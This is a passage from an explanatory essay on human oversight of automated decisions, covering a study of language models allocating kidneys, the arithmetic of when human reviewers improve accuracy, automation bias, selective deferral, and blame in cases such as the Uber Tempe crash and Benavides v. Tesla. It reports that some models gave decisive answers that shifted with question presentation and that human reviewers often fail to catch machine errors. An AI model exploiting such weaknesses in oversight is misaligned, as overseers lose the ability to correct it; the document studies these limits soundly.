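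Moor's best defence is that applying a priority is different from deciding it. A parking meter applies a city's policy on how long people may park, but the council decided the policy and can change it. Moor also gave people a duty to keep questioning a computer's role. Together, his prohibition and this duty require that people be able to find out which priorities a system applies, and to set and revise them. They can do this even if every system has values in it. Rudner similarly wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making and the ones they might have made instead, because unconscious judgements leave part of the method "scientifically out of control".

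This defence works well for thresholds, because a committee can see the number and change it. It works less well for the choice of outcome or training data, where the committee has to know what to ask. With a language model, there may be no number to change and no document recording the priority.

### Who gets the kidney

Researchers can still discover a language model's priorities by giving it many choices and looking for a pattern. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They described two patients who both needed the only available kidney and asked the models who should get it. Other researchers had already put the same choices to people, so the team could compare the models' answers with human ones.

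The simplest test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependent family members. Each model went through the set 60 times. Like most people, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were much less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer. People may have considered the effect on the patient's family, which some models gave less weight.

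A harder test showed how the models weighed one consideration against another. It used eight types of patient, who were either 30 or 70 years old, drank either once a month or five times a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The researchers compared the models' choices between every pair of types with those of 289 people. The models agreed with people about the two best and two worst candidates, but many models put drinking ahead of age, while people tended to put age first. Some models decided on a single consideration. Both DeepSeek models, for example, always chose the younger patient. People also cared most about age, but would sometimes choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

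This difference matters for anyone who hopes to control a model by checking its values one at a time. A hospital that tested a DeepSeek model on age alone, drinking alone and health alone might be satisfied with all three answers. It would have to test cases that combined these factors to learn that no amount of drinking or illness could outweigh age.

Dickerson and colleagues also used cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In the divisive cases, most models often chose the patient whom most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life the transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

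### Models that rarely hesitate

Answers varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. In the 14 simple pairs, about 17% of people's answers differed from the majority's. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answer differed from its usual one 0.2% to 6% of the time.

The researchers then added an option to flip a coin. People used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or a statement that the patients were too similar made some difference for a few models, but they still rarely chose it.

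This isn't obviously a fault. A hospital would want the same two patients to get the same answer every time, and a fair rule for allocating kidneys would be as consistent as the models. The majority's answer isn't necessarily right either. The people in these studies came mostly from rich Western countries, and the choices left out medical compatibility, which matters a great deal in real transplants. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study, so its figures are a poor guide to how the best current systems would choose.

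A better reason for concern is that the models' consistency was partly an artifact of how the questions were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when they answered each question separately. In the 14 simple pairs, the same change made Claude 3.5 Haiku switch its preferred patient 36% of the time, though Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. Whether a model can see its earlier answers has nothing to do with who deserves a kidney. A committee could hardly defend a priority that depended on how a technician had arranged the questions, even if it could defend a strict rule that age comes first.

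Decisive answers can also hide disagreement from the people who have to act on them. A doctor who sees a firm recommendation may not realise that a third of her colleagues would have chosen the other patient. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing several plausible recommendations and indicating how many people would favour each.

Developers can change some of this with more training. The researchers further trained four smaller open models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of the choices, up from 58% before the extra training. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases using yes-or-no questions, did slightly better at 78%. So when a choice is based on three known facts, a hospital could use a program whose rules anyone can read and lose no accuracy.

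The extra training was less successful at teaching the models when to hesitate. They began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had made a definite choice. Where the person had chosen to flip a coin, the models failed to do so more than 75% of the time.

### What people can settle beforehand

People can make many value choices before any patient or defendant arrives. They can decide what a system should predict, how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more patient, and which measure of fairness to prioritize when two conflict. They can also list facts that must not count, such as how much a patient drinks, and adopt a lottery for ties. These choices affect many cases in a similar way, so a committee can work out their effects, publish its reasons and change its mind later. If nobody makes them deliberately, they will be left to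 the developers or to the default settings of their tools.

People notice other value choices only when a particular case raises them. Suppose two patients are equal under every rule a transplant committee has written, and a nurse mentions that one of them is the only carer for a disabled brother. The committee never considered whether this should count. Its members may not know what they think until they have discussed it, and they may then realise that they can't count this patient's caring role without asking about every other patient's family. A longer list of rules would cover some such cases, but nobody can list every fact that might matter.

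The committee's answer can then become a rule for later patients, much as a court's decision becomes a precedent. If ten similar cases come up in a year, the committee has good reason to set a general rule and let the software apply it. The boundary between value choices and technical ones therefore moves as an institution gains experience, although new treatments and new kinds of patients will keep producing cases that its rules don't cover.

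This arrangement works only if somebody recognises which cases need discussion. The kidney study suggests that it would be unwise to rely on a model to express indecision in those cases. The committee could set conditions for referring a case, such as two patients having nearly equal expected benefits, or the notes containing a fact that the rules don't mention. That would catch the case of the disabled brother, as long as the nurse had time to ask about the patient's family and wrote down the answer.

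## Do human reviewers correct machine errors?

Sending a case to a person helps only if the person decides it better than the machine would have. Many institutions go further and have someone review every output, expecting a person and a machine together to make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. They will make fewer only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than she makes right ones wrong.

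### What a reviewer adds and takes away

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, and is right with probability a. A reviewer checks every answer. She catches a share d of the errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct answers. Accuracy after review is then

a + (1 − a)d − af

The middle term represents the machine errors the reviewer corrects, and the last term the errors she introduces. The example below covers 1,000 cases and assumes she catches half of the machine's errors (d = 0.5) and overturns one correct answer in twenty (f = 0.05).

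| | Software right 90% of the time | Software right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she corrects | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers she overturns | 45 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 95 | 59 |

The same reviewer raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5% with the weaker software and lowers it from 98% to 94.1% with the better one. Review improves accuracy only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), which is 9 for the weaker software and 49 for the better one. Her d/f is 10, so she raises accuracy if the software is right less than about 91% of the time and lowers it if the software is more accurate than that. To improve on the 98% software while catching half of its errors, she would have to overturn no more than about 1% of its correct answers.

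The formula applies only when there are two possible answers, because then overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. If three patients need one bed, the reviewer may replace one wrong choice with another. The comparison also depends on d and f staying the same when the software improves, which is doubtful. The errors that better software still makes may be harder to spot, which would lower d, but a reviewer who knows the software is good may also leave more of its answers alone, which would lower f. A hospital therefore can't assume that figures measured before an update still hold after it.

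Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the ten errors the reviewer corrects are patients the 98% accurate software would have missed, the 49 she introduces are false alarms, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 90 units and causes 49, so the hospital should keep her even though she makes the system less accurate.

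People may also disagree about which answers are correct, which is a harder problem. Suppose the software correctly predicts which patient would benefit most from the last bed, and the doctor gives it to someone who has waited longer. The formula would count this as changing a correct answer to a wrong one. But she may accept the prediction and think that waiting time should count for more, and measuring d and f can't show whether she is right. The formula applies only to the parts of a decision where people agree on what makes an answer correct.

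### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or act because it raised a false one. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some people an automated aid for a simulated flight task. The aid was usually right, but people who had it missed events it did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People who had only the instruments did better at monitoring.

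Experience with a machine may not teach people to correct its errors. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes a newer experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they worked with it over several rounds and had an explanation of how it worked.

Some people have the opposite problem and ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the evidence for it. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people used admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do. Those who had seen an algorithm make errors became less willing to rely on it, even when the evidence showed that it forecast better than people did.

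Automation bias mainly lowers d, because the reviewer accepts errors she could have caught. Algorithm aversion mainly raises f, because she rejects answers she should have accepted. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where someone could in principle find out the truth at the time, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best predictor will often be wrong. This may partly explain why the two literatures seem to contradict each other. A reviewer who accepts everything has a d and an f of zero, so she adds no errors, but the hospital is paying for a review that corrects none.

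### What happened when researchers measured it

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

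People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.23). When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination usually beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of this evidence is about something close to review.

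One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference clearly because it used the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds and spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

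Results differed very widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The comparison with the better of the two also assumes that an institution knows beforehand which is better. If it doesn't, a combination that always beats people alone may be a sensible choice.

Experts can have the same trouble as ordinary participants. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, either alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as good if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI system dates from 2019, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as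 a test of AI.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not simply ignoring it. Seeing the predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Access to the clinical history did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists could make good use of information that the AI lacked.

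Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly assumed they were independent of their own reading of the X-ray. In an invented example of the second mistake, half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray that makes the disease 70% likely, and the AI also gives 70% because of the same shadow. The right estimate is still 70%, but if she counts the two as independent evidence, she will arrive at about 84%. If she treats only patients whose risk is above 80%, she will then treat this patient when she shouldn't. In the researchers' model, the AI's help can be harmful if radiologists count the same evidence twice, but not if they only give the AI too little weight.

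The best evidence that reviewers can catch serious errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. If the tool put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool some wrong data, so some workers had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did.

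When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They apparently noticed something the tool had missed. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

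The workers were therefore much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and nobody knows what would have happened in the reports that workers chose not to investigate. The study does show trained people resisting a machine's errors in real cases, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Unlike the radiologists, who saw the same X-ray as the AI, the workers had heard the call and could look up the correct records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool existed.

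### Newer systems

All these results predate the current generation of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by slightly more than before (g = −0.35).

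The pattern held despite such a large change in the technology. But AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each step. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models tested are probably older than those people now use. In the earlier analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the newer experiments people gained more from AI that explained itself. The experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gain.

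Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people would stop a machine from discriminating (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

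Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They tended to favour women when they decided alone, showed no preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. Yet they didn't follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than biased towards them, though the discriminatory system's prejudice evidently still influenced their choices.

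The design makes the result a little less surprising. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and in the researchers' tests the discriminatory models predicted performance better than the fair ones (about 91% accuracy against 85%). Someone who followed the discriminatory system might have noticed the discrimination but preferred to earn more. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. If so, they needed the company to tell them clearly what mattered, and getting better at spotting errors would not have helped. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The systems were small statistical models trained on 528 people, so the experiment is better evidence about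 reviewers than about current AI.

### Green's case against oversight rules

If reviewers are this unreliable, rules that require them may do too little good and may also do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some protect an official's discretion to disagree with it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged about three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants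 than on white defendants with the same score.

Second, he argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more objective than people and then, when critics point out its errors, reply that a person makes the final decision. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as precise and objective, but defended it as only a "second opinion". After a false facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose that system were more responsible for the arrest than the officers who used it.

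He finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult it if it must never change a sentence.

If software is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time. Some guidance makes review worse by treating such high agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. Pressure to disagree more often would make the reviewer overturn correct answers.

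Green opposes removing the reviewers and letting algorithms decide. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the people overseeing it will improve the results. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He would let trustworthy algorithms make most decisions that need little discretion, and keep untrustworthy ones out of decisions that need a lot of it. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has since agreed with part of his diagnosis, warning that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be a way to deflect accountability.

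Green's evidence for his second argument is weaker than for his first. He shows that officials use reviewers as an excuse, but not that they would have rejected the algorithms without that excuse. He also says that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That is good advice for faults the agency knows about, but in Allegheny County nobody knew about the fault, the tool was still useful in most cases, and the workers prevented some of the damage.

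But his criticism would partly hold even if reviewers were perfect, because they would correct only individual decisions. For example, if a city should not use facial recognition to watch its residents at all, a reviewer who removes every false match makes the system harder to oppose.

### Giving reviewers a better chance

Most of the reviewers in these studies worked under poor conditions, and Green accepts that better ones might help. The most promising change is to give reviewers information that the machine doesn't have, as the call workers had. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers in the radiology study, suggested training AI to focus on what the person isn't already looking at. Its predictions would be less accurate on their own but add more to what the person knows.

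A hospital could also ask the doctor to record her own view before she sees the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. But this removes much of the saving from using the software, because she has to do the whole job first. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people rely on machines more when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. A nurse who must check 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each, which may be enough to read a chart but not to examine a patient.

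Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool, but they still declined to investigate about a third of the reports it had flagged as mandatory. Requiring approval probably prevents some good overrides as well as bad ones, so an agency should find out which it prevents more often.

To find that out, and to improve, reviewers need to learn whether they were right. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained that they were never told. Feedback is slow or missing in many jobs, and accurate machines make it scarcer. If software is right 98% of the time, 1,000 reviewed cases contain only about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 10 of them might have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The hospital could learn more by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, as airports do when they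 insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This would measure d, and planting correct answers that look odd would help to measure f. The piece in The Parliament Magazine argues that European rules should require tests of human oversight.

None of this makes review reliable by itself. According to Green, training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Bainbridge described another difficulty, which is that people must judge a machine chosen because it does the job better than they do.

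### Sending only some cases to people

Another response is to stop reviewing everything. Under selective deferral, the machine decides the cases it handles well and sends the others to a person. For each kind of case, the designers estimate the expected loss if the machine decides (L_M), which is the probability of each error multiplied by how bad it would be. They make the same estimate for the person (L_H) and add the cost of her time (c). A case goes to the person when

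L_M > L_H + c

Suppose all errors are equally bad, the person is wrong in 25% of cases, and the time she spends on each case is as bad as 0.02 errors. The machine should then decide any case in which its chance of error is below 27%. In an invented batch of 1,000 cases, the machine has a 3% chance of error in each of 700 and a 40% chance in each of the other 300.

| Who decides | Expected errors | Cost of people's time | Total loss |
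|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all 1,000 | 141 | 0 | 141 |
| Person decides all 1,000 | 250 | 20 | 270 |
| Machine decides 700, person decides 300 | 96 | 6 | 102 |

The person is much worse than the machine overall, but the two together do better than either alone because she handles only the cases where she does better than the machine. She never sees the other 700, so she can't introduce errors there.

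In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested ways to divide fact-checking between people and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes after seeing GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. When GPT-4o was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than GPT-4o alone, mostly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy was to let GPT-4o decide those statements and send the uncertain ones to people. Showing people its estimates for the uncertain ones made almost no further difference. The researchers used the first stage of the experiment to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested all five, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

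They also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be barely more accurate than letting the model decide everything. They ran no new tests with people for this estimate, and the original participants were not professional fact-checkers. On this task, at least, people's advantage seems to be disappearing as models improve.

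The radiology experiment led to a similar conclusion, that most cases were best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone. Few were best left to a radiologist with the AI's help, unless radiologists could learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own properly. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the experiment's researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have urged radiology departments to consider dividing the work this way.

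If an error would be a hundred times as bad as usual, the expected loss is a hundred times as large whether the machine or a person decides. The cost of the person's time then hardly matters, but under the rule the case should still go to whichever is less likely to be wrong. High stakes therefore justify paying for a person's time only if she would do better than the machine, or if there is another reason to want a person, such as having someone answerable for the decision.

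The estimates are hard to get. The machine's stated confidence has to match how often it is right, but a machine can report high confidence when it is wrong, as the warning system did when it identified the rising moon as a missile attack. The hospital also needs the person's error rate on the cases she would receive. If she is wrong 25% of the time overall but 45% of the time on the difficult ones, the 300 cases in the example should have stayed with the machine. Someone also has to decide how bad each kind of error is, as with alert thresholds.

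Even a machine whose confidence is accurate on average can keep cases it should refer to a person. Suppose it is 97% confident about each of 100 patients and gets 97 of them right. Five of the 100 are on dialysis, and it is wrong about three of those five. A doctor who is wrong 25% of the time would do much better with these five, but the machine is as confident about them as about the others, so it never refers them. The reverse happens in the model by Greenwood and colleagues, where a person who can't tell some cases apart will sometimes hand the machine one she should have kept.

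Someone who knows about the dialysis patients can add a rule that sends all of them to a doctor. To find groups that nobody knows about, the hospital has to check some of the machine's confident decisions. If it picks 5% of them at random, a doctor will see on average only one of every 20 dialysis cases that the machine decides, and the machine will be wrong about 12 of those 20. The hospital may therefore need to check a larger share at first, and to check separately any group where it has reason to expect trouble.

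## Who is held responsible when a shared decision goes wrong?

When a shared decision goes wrong, the person nearest the machine often gets most of the blame. A reviewer who misses a machine's error may have been careless, or she may have had no real chance of catching it. If blame depended on what people knew and could have changed, much of it would go to people who weren't present, such as the designer who decided when an alarm would sound or the manager who decided how many staff would keep watch.

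### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had only limited control over, while the technology's reputation stays intact. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room did not directly show the water level they needed to know, and the reading they relied on instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also put up with clogged pipes for weeks rather than shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles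 Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error.

Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which started again whenever he began to correct his mistake. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes.

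Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the people who sued blamed the machine or its manufacturer. Elish points out that its operators could not have known it was malfunctioning, and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry. She expects operators to be wrongly blamed mostly in the days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has traced the causes.

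Elish's cases show that the pattern exists, but they can't show how common it is, because she chose famous accidents and relied heavily on press coverage. The pilot who raised the nose also made a real mistake. One way to judge an operator fairly is to imagine competent replacements in the same situation, with the same training and instruments. If most of them would have done better, the operator deserves some blame, though other people may deserve it too. Otherwise, the blame belongs with whoever designed the job.

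### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

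| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
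| 1.2 | Detects an emergency; holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it reclassified her it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

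Uber chose the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. It relied on the driver to deal with emergencies. If a collision still threatened after the delay, the system braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not if it would just make it less severe. These settings are value choices, like a hospital's alert threshold, because they trade needless braking against injuries.

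Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not give priority to one system's commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

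Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her lawyers countered that she was reading a work messaging program on her company phone and that the show was playing on another phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Either way, she wasn't watching the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

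Uber had put two employees in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. The self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's before the crash. Uber's few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

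Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in an Arizona law journal. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but its report names Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause" and lists Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's choice of where to cross and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and so would the Volvo's own brakes. Uber's simulation suggests that its revised software would have too. When any one of several changes would have been enough, calling one failure the cause and the others contributing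 factors is partly a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the death.

Vasquez is therefore not a pure example of a moral crumple zone. A competent replacement would probably have seen Herzberg, so the court had grounds to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away. But Uber employed 254 safety drivers in Tempe and should have expected that some of them would look away too. It was wrong to blame only Vasquez, because planning for such lapses was the company's job, and nobody there faced a criminal charge for failing to do it.

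The case is weaker evidence of how courts divide blame in general, because Vasquez pleaded guilty and no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's. Prosecutors may also decline to charge a company because a crime would be hard to prove, even if they think it did something wrong.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the blame for a crash that happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, switched on. According to Electrek, he dropped his phone and bent down to get it, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car, which struck the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, puts the speed at 65 mph and adds that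 Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash, leaving 67% for the driver, McGee. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives the damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus another $200 million between them. McGee had already settled separately with both families.

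The $200 million is punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. It makes up more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay, so the total depends much more on how badly the jury thought Tesla had behaved than on the 33%.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Both sides were still filing arguments in the autumn of 2026. Tesla says that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

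Business groups have backed Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a party responsible for a third of a harm can still deserve punishment if its conduct was bad enough. The foundation separately argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) warns that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

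If the verdict stands, it will show that a driver can be obviously careless without bearing all the blame. A civil jury can express this more easily than a criminal court because it can divide responsibility into percentages. But the 33% isn't a measurement of how much Autopilot contributed, and another jury might have chosen 10% or 60%. The case also depended partly on what Tesla had led its customers to believe, so a company that described the same system accurately might owe much less. Uber could not have been accused of misleading Vasquez this way, because it had trained her for weeks to expect the car to fail.

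### Whether overseers feel responsible

Courts decide who is responsible after a crash, but how responsible an overseer feels beforehand may affect how carefully she watches. Faas and colleagues tested how this feeling changes when software narrows an overseer's choices. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In every video the drone got into trouble, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

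A safe action was available in each of the first nine videos, but in the last one every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were each responsible for that crash.

| | Two, four or six options | One option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions in the first nine videos | No significant difference between these groups | Significantly more than in any other group |
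| Time taken to decide | No significant difference between these groups | Significantly less |
| Own responsibility for the crash | No significant difference between these groups | Significantly lower |

The difference in felt responsibility was statistically significant (H = 98.87, p < 0.001), but H compares the groups' ranked answers, so it doesn't show how many points the ratings fell. People with a single option also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it.

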